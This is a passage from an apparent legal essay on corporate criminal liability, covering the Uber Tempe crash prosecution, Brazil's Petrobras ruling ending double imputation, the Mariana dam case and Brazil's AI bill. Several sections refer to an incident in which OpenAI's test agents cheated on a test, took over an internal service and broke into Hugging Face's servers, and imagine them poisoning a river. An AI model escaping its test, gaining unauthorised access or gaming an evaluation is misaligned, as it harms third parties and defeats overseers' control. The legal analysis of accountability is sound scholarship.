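That left Vasquez as the last safeguard. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that she had put her personal phone there, and phone records showed that it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, probably enough to prevent the crash or reduce its force.

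The NTSB also examined why Uber was relying on one person's attention. Until the autumn of 2017, two people had ridden in each car, one watching the road and the other recording the software's mistakes. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Managers could review the camera footage but rarely did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

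Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did that job.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so its finding of probable cause did not determine anyone's guilt.

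### The decision not to charge Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement avoided a court precedent on who is liable for self-driving cars. The criminal case took longer. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest.

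The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, replied on 4 March 2019. After what she called a very thorough review, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. With Uber out of the case, there was no longer a conflict of interest, so she sent the question of charging Vasquez back to Maricopa County. She also warned that the collision video probably gave a misleading picture of events and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen. The heading of the case file listed only Vasquez and Uber, which suggests that no one had proposed charging a manager.

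Streetsblog's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) argued that the decision not to charge Uber showed technology companies they could take "egregious risks" with untested products and go unpunished even after a death.

Arizona's law on company crime may explain the decision better than leniency does. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company can commit an offence in three ways:

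- It fails to carry out a specific duty imposed by law.
- Its directors, or a "high managerial agent" with authority over company policy, commit, authorise or recklessly tolerate the conduct.
- An employee of any rank commits the offence on the job and on the company's behalf, but only if the offence is minor or the statute defining it makes companies liable.

Prosecutors eventually charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Because that is a felony and she had no say in company policy, her offence could not easily be attributed to Uber under Arizona law. It might have been under the federal rule of vicarious corporate liability, since she was driving for Uber's benefit, even though her phone use did not serve the company. Arizona's rule for serious crimes is closer to the English identification rule, under which Tesco escaped liability. Prosecutors in the Tempe case could therefore name and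 charge an offender, but she was too junior to make the company guilty.

A minor offence would have been easier to attribute to Uber. But the Arizona Legislature's *Fines against enterprises* ordinarily limits a company's fine to 20,000 dollars for the most serious class of misdemeanour, compared with a million dollars for a felony.

### The sewer company that Arizona did convict

Arizona has convicted a company of homicide over poor safety. In October 2001 two men died after breathing poisonous gas in an underground sewage tank in Yuma that belonged to Far West Water & Sewer, and a third was severely injured trying to rescue one of them. A jury acquitted the company of manslaughter but convicted it of negligent homicide and four other felonies. In *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (2010), the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the verdict and $1.77 million in fines and penalties.

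According to Past Paper Hero's case summary, *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, the judges accepted that the company's president and a supervisor were high managerial agents because they had real discretion over safety, so their guilty minds could count as the company's. Prosecutors also charged individuals. The president was convicted of negligent homicide in his own trial, and a foreperson pleaded guilty to endangerment.

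Uber's case differed from Far West's in ways that could justify Polk's decision. The court called Far West's safety programme "virtually non-existent", according to the Arizona Attorney General (2010). Far West had no written safety policies and no means of rescuing anyone from the tank. Uber gave drivers three weeks of training, banned phones and fired people for using them. A prosecutor trying to prove that a senior manager had recklessly tolerated distracted driving would have had to explain those dismissals. The defence could also have argued that managers could not have consciously tolerated what Vasquez was doing, because nobody had watched her footage and so nobody knew about it. On that argument, Uber's failure to check its own cameras makes it harder to convict.

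A negligence charge would avoid that difficulty because it doesn't require awareness of the risk. Prosecutors could have argued that whoever approved testing with a single driver, the Volvo's automatic emergency braking disabled and no one watching the cameras had fallen far below a reasonable standard. But they would have needed to find one sufficiently senior person who was responsible for enough of those decisions.

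The remaining route, breach of a specific legal duty, was also weak because Arizona had imposed few duties on companies testing these cars. When Uber began testing there, the state's only special requirement was that somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary. Uber could say it had put Vasquez in the driver's seat for that purpose.

### The case against Vasquez

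A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the following month, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Canadian broadcaster CKOM. Allister Adel, then the Maricopa County Attorney, presented the case as one about distracted driving, which she called "an issue of great importance in our community" (KTAR, *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*).

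Vasquez's lawyers denied that she had been watching a show on her phone. In *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that her personal phone was playing the show on the passenger seat and that she was only listening to it, which they said Uber allowed. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, and that she was looking at it because Uber required drivers to monitor a constant stream of messages from headquarters. They accused the police of misidentifying the phones and argued that the mistake had carried over into the NTSB's report.

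If they were right, Uber's instructions had taken her eyes off the road, and the company's share of the blame would be much larger. But she had given the NTSB a different account. She had told its investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it.

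Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, so the dispute never went to a jury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Newsday (2023) reports that one of her lawyers, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the judge Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

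### Who contributed and who was punished

| Who | Contribution to the crash | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Looked down for about five of the last six seconds | Criminal conviction and probation; Uber suspended her and later laid her off |
| Uber's engineers | Designed software that discarded earlier positions and delayed emergency braking | No known charge |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second person, rarely checked footage and had no formal safety plan | No known charge |
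| Uber | Employed all of them and put the car on the road | Civil settlement and loss of permission to test in Arizona; no charge |
| Volvo | Enabled Uber to switch off its emergency braking | No known charge |
| Arizona's transport department | Did not vet test programmes | Criticism from the NTSB |

Apart from Vasquez's part in it, the harm was diffuse because the danger came from a combination of decisions. Delaying the brakes to avoid false alarms might have been reasonable with a second person watching the road, and using one driver might have been reasonable with Volvo's braking switched on. By contrast, the evidence against Vasquez concerned one person over a few seconds, and investigators had it on video.

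### Whether punishing individuals deters best

One argument for requiring an individual culprit is that companies act only through people. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, whereas an employee who might go to prison has a strong personal reason to take care. On this view, the state will prevent more harm by finding the person responsible than by prosecuting the firm.

The argument is somewhat persuasive in the Tempe case. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones in its cars, and Arizona law prohibits watching a screen image while driving. If she was watching television, she chose to, and fear of prosecution might deter another driver from doing the same.

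The threat of prosecution could do much less to keep a driver's attention from wandering than to keep her off the phone. The NTSB cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse as the systems fail less often. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds partly answers that question, but it is based on a driver who is already paying attention.

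Uber was better placed than the driver to reduce the risk, because it could make safety changes that no driver could make, even under threat of prison. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation, the new software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg.

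But Uber made them without being convicted, and before Polk announced her decision. The death, the bad publicity and the loss of its Arizona test sites may have been enough. A prosecution might have given Uber little more reason to change, although it could still have been a warning to other developers.

Individual punishment might deter more if it reached the people who set the conditions. Arizona did this in the case of Far West, whose president was sentenced to seven years' probation and 840 hours of community service teaching safety classes, according to EHS Today's *Arizona*. The Tempe case shows that prosecutors looking for a person to charge may settle on the one nearest the harm, because the evidence against that person is the clearest, but it doesn't show that punishing individuals fails in general.

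Vasquez's conviction can still be fair, because the failings of Uber's managers did not cancel her duty to a stranger on the road. One group of prosecutors cleared Uber and another charged her, and each had to judge the evidence against one party. The objection is that her conviction is not a full answer to Herzberg's death.

A later case in California offers limited support for the pattern. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. Newsday described it as probably the first felony case against a motorist using a partially automated system. The case for holding the driver responsible was simpler than in Arizona, because the driver was using a car already on sale rather than testing an unfinished product under an employer's instructions.

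AI agents usually have no equivalent of a driver. In OpenAI's case, the closest may be the on-call staff who let the test continue in June. A law that required a human defendant would give prosecutors a reason to start with them, although other people had decided how to run the test and when to restart it.

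## Petrobras and the end of Brazil's double imputation rule

In Arizona, prosecutors cleared the company and convicted its driver. After an oil spill in Brazil, the courts dismissed the charges against the only two people accused, then ended the case against Petrobras because no human defendant remained. They were applying double imputation (*dupla imputação*), the level 1 rule that a company could be tried only alongside a person. Brazil's Supreme Court rejected the rule in 2013, in a ruling on the same spill.

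### The spill and the three defendants

On 16 July 2000 about four million litres of crude oil escaped from a refinery in Araucária, in the southern state of Paraná. The refinery belonged to Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. According to the indictment, the oil polluted the Barigui and Iguaçu rivers, killed fish and land animals, and destroyed much of the vegetation along the banks.

On 2 August 2001, federal prosecutors charged Petrobras, its president Henri Philippe Reichstul and the refinery's superintendent Luiz Eduardo Valente Moreira. A judge accepted the charges the next day. The Supreme Court's preliminary ruling of May 2013 quotes the accusation that the three had run a highly dangerous business without the management measures and available technology that could have stopped a simple technical or human failure from becoming a catastrophe (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *Ag.Reg.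 no Recurso Extraordinário 548.181 Paraná*, 2013). Prosecutors did not allege that anybody had decided to spill oil. A prosecution over an AI developer's safety failures would probably take a similar form.

The charge came under article 54 of Law 9.605/1998, Brazil's environmental crimes law. The article punishes anyone who causes pollution of any kind at levels that harm or could harm human health, kill animals or destroy a significant amount of plant life. A person faces one to four years in prison, or up to five in aggravated cases, such as pollution that cuts off a community's water supply. The negligent version of the offence carries a maximum of one year.

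Reichstul left the case first, after a panel of the Supreme Court held in 2005 that the indictment had not connected his conduct to the leak. Justice Gilmar Mendes pointed out that Petrobras had more than 14,000 kilometres of pipelines, and that the president's relationship to any one of them differed from the company's.

Petrobras had meanwhile asked the courts to stop its own prosecution. A regional court refused, but the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court on ordinary federal law, granted the request. It dismissed the charge against Moreira, reasoning that he was in the same position as Reichstul, and held that the case against the company had to end too because no human defendant was left.

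The comparison between the two men was doubtful, because Moreira ran the refinery where the oil escaped, whereas Reichstul ran a national company from far away. Justice Rosa Weber, who later wrote the Supreme Court's ruling, said she might have decided Moreira's case differently. But she could not reopen it, because a mistake in weighing the facts does not breach the Constitution. Double imputation had therefore allowed a questionable decision about one manager to free the company without anyone assessing the evidence against it.

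### No crime without human action

The Superior Court of Justice justified its rule with a Latin maxim, *nullum crimen sine actio humana*, meaning "no crime without human action". The court reasoned that every crime requires an act and a company can act only through people, so a charge against a company must describe what a person did in their role there, and prosecutors must charge that person as well. The court accepted that the Constitution allows companies to be criminally liable and disagreed with prosecutors only about the conditions for that liability.

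Even if companies act only through people, a person can act without committing a crime. One engineer may postpone an inspection because she expects the alarm to catch any leak, while another makes the alarm less sensitive because he expects the inspection to take place. Both have acted, but perhaps neither has committed a crime. The maxim would then support requiring proof of some human conduct behind the harm, but not requiring that a person stand trial.

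Weber also pointed out that if a company's liability depended on a person's, a court could hardly acquit the person and convict the company without contradicting itself. Double imputation would therefore nearly require convicting a person, although its supporters spoke only of charging one.

She acknowledged that the rule follows naturally if one sees a company's action as nothing more than the action of its managers and employees. But she argued that the Superior Court of Justice had taken concepts developed for individuals, who act consciously towards a goal, and applied them unchanged to an organisation. She thought companies needed their own concepts of action and blame, or at least adapted ones.

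### The Supreme Court's ruling

Federal prosecutors appealed in February 2007. A single justice rejected the appeal that year, but in May 2013 the First Panel, a group of five justices, unanimously agreed to hear it. The panel decided the case by three votes to two on 6 August 2013. Dias Toffoli and Luís Roberto Barroso voted with Weber, while Luiz Fux and Marco Aurélio dissented. The full judgment is the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Recurso Extraordinário 548.181 Paraná* (2013).

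The decision depended on article 225(3) of the Constitution, which subjects those who harm the environment to "criminal and administrative" penalties, whether they are "individuals or legal entities". The clause does not mention a human co-defendant. Weber held that courts could not add a condition that the clause neither stated nor implied, especially one that would defeat its purpose.

That purpose, as she understood it, was to deal with the difficulty of finding culprits inside companies. Modern corporations divide work between departments and ranks, and decisions often pass through several stages. She drew on the Spanish-language scholar Silvina Bacigalupo, who argues that corporate harm usually comes from prolonged poor attention to risk and cannot be traced to a single decision. Dividing the work also divides the authority, so each employee is only partly responsible. According to the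 ruling's official summary, responsibility will often be so diluted that no individual can be held criminally liable.

Weber's other argument was about who gets punished when prosecutors must find a person. She quoted Vladimir Passos de Freitas, a Brazilian writer on environmental crime, who says that before companies could be prosecuted, punishment usually fell on an employee at the bottom of the hierarchy. The Brazilian scholar Sérgio Salomão Shecaira adds that punishing such employees achieves little, because the company can replace them and they have almost no influence on how it behaves. Vasquez, the Uber test driver, was also a replaceable employee at the bottom of the hierarchy, with almost no influence on how the company behaved.

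Under point 4 of the summary, prosecutors and judges should still try to identify the departments and people whose work produced the offence, to establish whether those people were carrying out their normal duties and whether they acted in the company's interest or for its benefit. But the company could still stand trial if, for example, an investigator found that a maintenance department, a safety committee and a control room each contributed to a spill and that none of their members committed a crime.

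The panel ordered the case against Petrobras to continue, but the time limit for prosecution may already have expired. Weber calculated that prosecutors had twelve years from the judge's acceptance of the charges. The judge had signed that decision on 3 August 2001, and the Supreme Court heard the appeal on 6 August 2013. Weber thought the period began only when the signed decision reached the court registry, but the papers before her did not reliably show that date, so she left the question to the trial court. Toffoli, who voted with her, thought it very likely that the period had expired. The courts had spent almost all of those twelve years arguing about who could be a defendant, and had held no trial on whether Petrobras had taken proper care of its refinery.

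### The two dissents

Marco Aurélio objected on practical grounds that the charge carried a prison sentence and nobody was left who could serve it. He wondered who would be chosen to carry out the sentence if the court found Petrobras guilty. He thought the prosecution was a lost cause and that the Superior Court of Justice had been right to end it.

Weber explained that Law 9.605/1998 has separate penalties for companies, including fines, suspension or closure of their activities, and forced liquidation. A judge who convicted Petrobras would therefore impose a corporate penalty. The prison terms in article 54 apply to people, though they also help set the time limit for prosecution.

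Fux raised more fundamental objections, which he took from several Brazilian criminal law scholars, including Miguel Reale Júnior, René Ariel Dotti and Cezar Roberto Bitencourt. He said there was no time for a deeper study of the subject and joined Marco Aurélio. He made four points:

- Article 225(3) exposes companies only to administrative penalties, and individuals to criminal ones.
- The Constitution makes punishment personal, so it cannot fall on a company.
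- Punishing a company means punishing without fault.
- Punishment is meant to reform the offender, and nobody can reform a company in that sense.

The majority answered the first objection most convincingly. Weber noted that the clause names individuals and companies together, then joins "criminal" and "administrative" with "and". If it meant only that individuals face criminal penalties and companies face administrative ones, it would add almost nothing to existing law. Barroso also found the wording unmistakable, although he knew that many criminal law scholars regretted it.

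The majority replied only indirectly to the objection based on the personal nature of punishment. Toffoli quoted the view, from a commentary, that offences by companies and by people fall under separate legal regimes. If so, a company that pays a fine is answering only for its own offence. The shareholders still bear the cost, but they also bear the cost of administrative fines, which Fux's scholars accept.

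The objection about fault is harder to answer, because the judges in the majority disagreed about it. Barroso compared article 225(3) with the rule that makes the Brazilian state pay for damage caused by its services without proof of fault. He reasoned that where the Constitution does not distinguish between kinds of liability, it permits any of them. Weber set out conditions for attributing an offence to a company, but left scholars and later courts to work out what corporate blame consists of. A company charged after 2013 could therefore know that it might be tried alone, but not exactly what the prosecution had to prove about its state of mind.

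As for reform, Weber relied on other purposes of punishment. Corporate liability stops a company from profiting from offences that serve its interests, and it gives managers and technical staff a reason to prevent them. A court can also pursue something close to reform by suspending a company's activities until it makes them safe.

Fux's objections would also rule out more than the dissent needed. If companies cannot be criminally liable at all, prosecutors could not have charged Petrobras even alongside its president. The Superior Court of Justice had rejected that view when it accepted corporate liability on the condition that a person be charged too. Fux does not explain, in any of his four points, why a human co-defendant would make a company's punishment personal, based on fault, or capable of reforming the company.

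### Brazil on the four levels

The ruling clearly abolished level 1. It also abolished level 2, since Weber endorsed the view that prosecutors can charge the company alone when they do not know who committed the offence. The remaining question is whether some person, even an unknown one, must have committed the offence, as level 3 requires.

Weber's reasoning supports level 4. She described cases in which each person's part is too small or incomplete to be a crime, and said that companies should be punishable in those cases too. She treated the difficulty of finding culprits and the absence of culprits as almost the same problem, although a level 3 rule would deal only with the first. The majority's conclusion covers both.

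A court must still attribute the offence to the company, however, and here the legislature has set a demanding condition.

### The condition in article 3

Under article 3 of Law 9.605/1998, a company is criminally liable when the offence results from a decision of its legal or contractual representative, or of its governing body, and serves the company's interest or benefit. The company's liability does not exclude that of the individuals involved. Read literally, the decision requirement resembles the English identification rule. A refinery worker's choice to empty a tank into a river to save time does not meet it.

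Weber read it somewhat loosely. She said a judge must examine whether the harmful act resulted from the company's normal decision-making. It would also be enough if the company's decision-making bodies knew of the act and accepted it or did nothing to stop it. The people involved must have been carrying out their ordinary duties, in line with the company's practices and goals. At the end of her opinion, she described the test as covering "deliberations or acts" by individuals or units linked to the company, which could include people well below the board.

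The requirement of interest or benefit is easier to meet. It excludes an employee who acted purely for personal gain or knowingly worked against the company. Someone who cuts a corner to keep production going still acts in the company's interest, even if the resulting disaster costs it a great deal of money.

Suppose that three workers at the varnish factory each switch off one safeguard, as before, but this time the blast pours solvent into a river. No worker has committed a crime, but since 2013 that alone has not protected the company. On the literal reading, prosecutors would need a decision by a director or the board, such as a refusal to pay for a system that shows which safeguards are on. On Weber's reading, it might be enough that switching off safeguards was normal practice and management tolerated it. If the workers had broken a rule that the factory seriously enforced, the company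 would probably avoid liability on either reading.

Weber also quoted a French court's reasoning that an employee's mistake usually causes serious harm only because of how the company is organised. For instance, a manager may have given a complex task to an inexperienced worker, or nobody may have installed a warning device. This is effectively organisational fault. But article 3 refers to a decision, and a company may be badly organised because nobody decided anything. Weber's reference to complete inaction partly fills that gap, though it seems to apply when decision-makers already know about the problem.

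### The courts after 2013

Prosecutors had filed their appeal in early 2007, too early for it to fall under a procedure introduced that year, in which the Supreme Court chooses cases of general importance and settles the legal question for other courts too. The Petrobras ruling was therefore a strong precedent from one panel, but it did not formally bind judges in other cases, and those who preferred double imputation could go on applying it.

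The Superior Court of Justice abandoned its own rule in August 2015. In a case from Bahia, its Fifth Panel cited the Petrobras ruling and held that a company could be prosecuted for an environmental crime even if the person who had acted for it was not. This mattered in practice because most environmental prosecutions never reach the Supreme Court.

In 2022 the same court limited corporate liability in another way. Prosecutors in Paraná had charged an agricultural company with pollution, and another company then absorbed it. By a majority, the judges ended the prosecution because the charged company no longer existed and punishment may not pass from one offender to another. They left room for a different result if the merger was a fraud to avoid punishment. The scholars Fux cited had used the same principle to argue that companies could not be punished. The ruling could also end the prosecution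 of an AI start-up that a larger developer absorbs after an accident.

The disagreement within the Petrobras majority still matters because judges can cite the ruling for either view. A judge who follows Barroso can convict without much inquiry into fault, while one who follows Weber must look for a decision, an accepted practice or knowing inaction. The collapses of the Mariana and Brumadinho mining dams, in 2015 and 2019, gave prosecutors much larger cases in which to apply the ruling.

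### Which AI harms the rule can reach

The Petrobras ruling concerns only environmental crime. For most other offences, including homicide, fraud and hacking, Brazilian criminal law still punishes only individuals. Whether a company could be prosecuted over harm from AI therefore depends on the kind of damage the AI caused.

| Harm | Could the company face criminal charges? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
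| Exhaust from a data centre's generators makes neighbours ill | Yes | Article 54 covers pollution of any kind that harms health |
| A data centre's waste water kills the fish in a river | Yes | Article 54 covers the death of animals |
| An AI agent running a refinery opens the wrong valve and oil reaches a river | Yes, if article 3 is satisfied | The offence depends on the pollution, whatever tool caused it |
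| AI agents break into another company's servers and copy data | No | Hacking is not an environmental crime |
| A chatbot's bad medical advice kills a patient | No | Only individuals can commit homicide |
| A model produces fake images that ruin somebody's reputation | No | The harm is not environmental |

Data centres, where developers train and run their models, are the most straightforward case. A data centre can have diesel generators, fuel tanks and cooling systems, so its owner is in much the same legal position as a factory owner. Carbon emissions from the electricity a data centre buys would be much harder to prosecute, because they come from somebody else's power station and prosecutors could hardly prove that one customer's share had harmed anyone's health.

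Article 54 also applies the aggravated penalties, even if no damage occurs, to anyone who fails to take precautions that the competent authority has demanded when there is a risk of serious or irreversible environmental harm. If an environmental agency ordered the owner of a data centre to replace a corroded fuel tank and the owner ignored the order, prosecutors could bring charges before the tank leaked. No comparable offence covers an AI developer that ignores a warning about its models' ability to hack.

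The refinery example is more difficult because it involves two companies. Under article 3, prosecutors would have to examine separately the refinery managers' decision to let an AI agent control the valves and the developer's decision to sell an agent that could make such a mistake. The refinery is the more likely defendant because its managers put the agent in charge of a dangerous process, while the developer may have sold the same agent to thousands of customers for harmless office work.

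Whether a company can be guilty of a crime in Brazil therefore depends more on the kind of harm than on the conduct behind it. Suppose a developer tests its agents carelessly and they escape. The company can be guilty if the agents interfere with a sewage plant and contaminate a river, but not if they damage a hospital's records. The carelessness is the same in both cases, and the damage to the hospital may be much worse.

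### The Hugging Face facts as a pollution case

To see how article 3 would apply to an AI developer, suppose the July 2026 break-in had happened in Brazil. While looking for help with their test, OpenAI's agents enter a chemical company's control system instead of Hugging Face's servers and open a valve, poisoning a river. OpenAI's staff know and decide the same things as in the company's own account.

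The lack of a human offender would no longer end the case, though it probably would under American hacking law. Prosecutors would have to find a decision that article 3 covers.

| Event | Who decided | Literal reading of article 3 | Weber's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the test without the usual filters | OpenAI, with no names given | Met if an executive with authority to represent the company approved it | Probably met, since testing was ordinary work |
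| Letting the test continue after the alert of 27 June | On-call response staff | Probably not met, because they did not represent the company | Possibly met, since the company had left such decisions to them |
| Restarting the hacking tests on 7 July | OpenAI, with no names given | Depends on who approved it | Probably met |
| Opening the valve | No human being | Not met | Met only if decision-makers knew and did nothing |

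The outcome depends on whether "decision" in article 3 means a decision to pollute or a decision to do something risky that led to pollution. On the first reading, OpenAI would not be liable, because its staff did not know where the agents were. The Petrobras ruling gives only indirect support to the second reading. Nobody at Petrobras decided to spill four million litres of oil. The indictment concerned missing precautions, and the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed against the company alone, but the panel was not deciding whether the charge satisfied article 3. Under the first reading, however, article 3 would exclude almost every industrial accident, and the negligent offence in article 54 would hardly ever apply to a company.

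The condition of interest or benefit would be easy to meet. OpenAI ran the tests to learn what its models could do, which serves its business. The agents' attempt to cheat undermined the results, but article 3 concerns the interest behind the company's decision. Weber excluded employees acting for themselves, and software has no private interests of that kind.

The mental element would also be easier to prove than under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires unauthorised access to be intentional, because negligence is enough for the lesser offence in article 54. Prosecutors may even be able to prove the more serious version, since Brazil's Criminal Code treats a crime as intentional if the offender wanted the result or accepted the risk of producing it. They could argue that whoever restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service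 had accepted the risk of another escape. The defence would reply that OpenAI had just blocked the known weaknesses and that nobody foresaw a poisoned river, which is a strong answer to a charge of intention but a weaker one to a charge of negligence.

Both arguments concern what particular people foresaw. If no single person at OpenAI knew enough to be negligent, a Brazilian court would have to decide whether the company itself could be. Weber's opinion gives good reasons to put the company on trial, but it doesn't resolve this question or provide a complete test for conviction.

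Prosecutors would also need the names, or at least the ranks, that OpenAI's public report leaves out. Under point 4 of the ruling, article 3 would therefore be easier to apply to an AI developer that recorded who approved each test, and on what information, than to one that left approvals to informal conversations. In the second case, a court might be tempted to treat the lack of any decision-maker as inaction by the company. Weber noted that corporate crimes rarely appear in board minutes.

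### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would not extend the Petrobras rule to AI. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024). It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level.

The version that the Senate approved sets administrative penalties. A regulator could fine a company up to two per cent of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (about nine million dollars) for each violation, and could suspend an AI system. Victims would claim damages under the existing consumer and civil codes. If the Hugging Face break-in happened in Brazil under such a law, the AI developer could therefore be fined and sued, but still not convicted.

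The bill may change before it becomes law. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi reported that the vote would wait until after that year's elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). In early November the bill was still before the Chamber, and Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, described a different dispute,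 over a provision that would make AI developers pay copyright owners.

Administrative penalties may be enough for many purposes. In August 2013, days before the Petrobras ruling, Brazil enacted an anti-corruption law that makes companies liable for bribery, through administrative fines and civil suits, even if no individual is held responsible. The legislature did this without changing criminal law, and it could do the same for AI. A regulator that needs only to show a violation would avoid the disputes over decisions and representatives that article 3 creates. The nine-million-dollar cap is the weak point, since that is a small sum for a leading AI developer.

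Congress could go further and create a corporate offence for dangerous AI testing. Weber wrote that the legislature is free, within constitutional limits, to decide which conduct is criminal and who can be guilty of it. On her view, a new offence would not need a constitutional clause like article 225(3). The scholars Fux cited would object that the Constitution makes punishment personal. That argument failed for pollution, where the Constitution expressly names companies, but it would have a better chance for AI, which the Constitution does not mention.

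## The Mariana and Brumadinho dams: Brazil's rule in practice

The Petrobras ruling allowed prosecutors to try a company alone, but the Supreme Court did not have to decide what they must prove. Two dam collapses in the state of Minas Gerais, in 2015 and 2019, tested the rule on a much larger scale. Both dams held tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore.

### The Mariana prosecution

The Fundão dam near Mariana collapsed on 5 November 2015 and killed 19 people. About 40 million cubic metres of waste destroyed villages and ran down the Doce river to the Atlantic (Hapuque, 2026, *TRF6 condena Samarco e três ex-gerentes pelo rompimento de Fundão*). The dam belonged to Samarco, which the mining groups Vale and BHP own equally.

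In 2016 federal prosecutors charged four companies and 22 people. They accused Samarco, Vale, BHP's Brazilian subsidiary and 21 of their directors, board members and managers of knowing for years about serious faults and carrying on regardless. The fourth company, VogBR, was an engineering firm that had certified the dam as stable a few months before it collapsed. Prosecutors said VogBR and its engineer, Samuel Loures, knew the certificate was false.

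Most of the individuals were no longer defendants in the main case by the time of the judgment. A judge moved the five who lived abroad into a separate case, and higher courts dismissed the charges against Samarco's board members because sitting on the board had not caused the collapse. The main case also no longer included homicide charges, only pollution, flooding and false reporting. Under double imputation, Vale and BHP would probably have left the main case along with the board members they had nominated, but the 2013 ruling kept them in it.

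The federal judge who tried the case nevertheless acquitted all four companies and the seven remaining people (Carvalho 2024). She accepted that the departure of the board members did not by itself protect Vale and BHP. But the prosecutors had never explained how or when either shareholder could have prevented the collapse. Neither shareholder had staff in executive jobs at Samarco, and no consultant had advised anyone to shut the dam. Vale paid Samarco to take some of Vale's waste, but the judge did not think this made Vale responsible for the dam's safety.

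### Why Samarco escaped conviction in 2024

The prosecutors came closest to a conviction with Samarco. Carvalho found that two managers, Daviély Silva and Germano Lopes, had failed to act and so raised the danger above the level the law permits. She thought a court could easily attribute their failures to the company. But the evidence did not prove that those failures caused the collapse, so she acquitted both managers and, "por ricochete" (by ricochet), Samarco.

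Samarco therefore escaped conviction because the judge lacked proof that the outcome would have been different if the managers had done their jobs, not because the culprits were unknown. The judge had identified two managers and the failures of each.

The main example is a warning that never reached Samarco's panel of independent experts or VogBR. Cracks appeared in the dam in August 2014, and Samarco quickly built an earth bank against it. The dam's original designer inspected the dam in September and wrote that part of the structure had begun to slide. He recommended a stronger bank and a further study, using a method suited to waste that may suddenly flow like a liquid. His firm emailed the draft to one Samarco engineer, who forwarded it to the two managers. Nobody at the trial could say why the panel and VogBR had not received it, or whose job it had been to pass it on.

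Carvalho then considered what would have happened if the report had circulated. The panel might have had good reasons to think the study unnecessary. A stronger bank might have saved the dam, or it might not have held. No expert evidence addressed the question, so she would not convict.

### Describing the conduct without naming the person

Carvalho read article 3 of the environmental crimes law as holding a company responsible for a human being's conduct. She took the 2013 ruling to mean that prosecutors need not name or try that person, but must still say what the person did and in what state of mind, and prove that the conduct caused the harm. She relied on the Brazilian scholar Alamiro Velludo Salvador Netto, who argues that a company can't defend itself unless it knows which conduct it is answering for.

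Suppose a mining company's records contain an unsigned order to keep raising a dam against an engineer's advice, and only five directors could have given it. If the extra height caused the dam to collapse, the company can be guilty even though nobody knows which director gave the order. Suppose instead that the records show inexperienced staff, consultants who never spoke to one another and a warning that nobody acted on. The company looks careless, but a court may be unable to identify a single order or omission that caused the collapse.

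This is level 3 of the individual requirement, whereas Justice Weber's reasoning in the Petrobras case pointed towards level 4. Brazil had abolished the rule that an individual must stand trial alongside the company, but the requirement returned as a problem of proof.

Carvalho did not claim that the result was good. She observed that directors, engineers and consultants had come and gone while the dam kept operating as Samarco wanted, and she thought responsibility for the whole could only belong to the company. She urged the legislature to allow convictions based on organisational fault, and suggested that the missing channel between Samarco's experts could support one. But unlike Spain, Brazil has no statute that describes a properly organised company, and she held that a judge could not invent the standard after the event.

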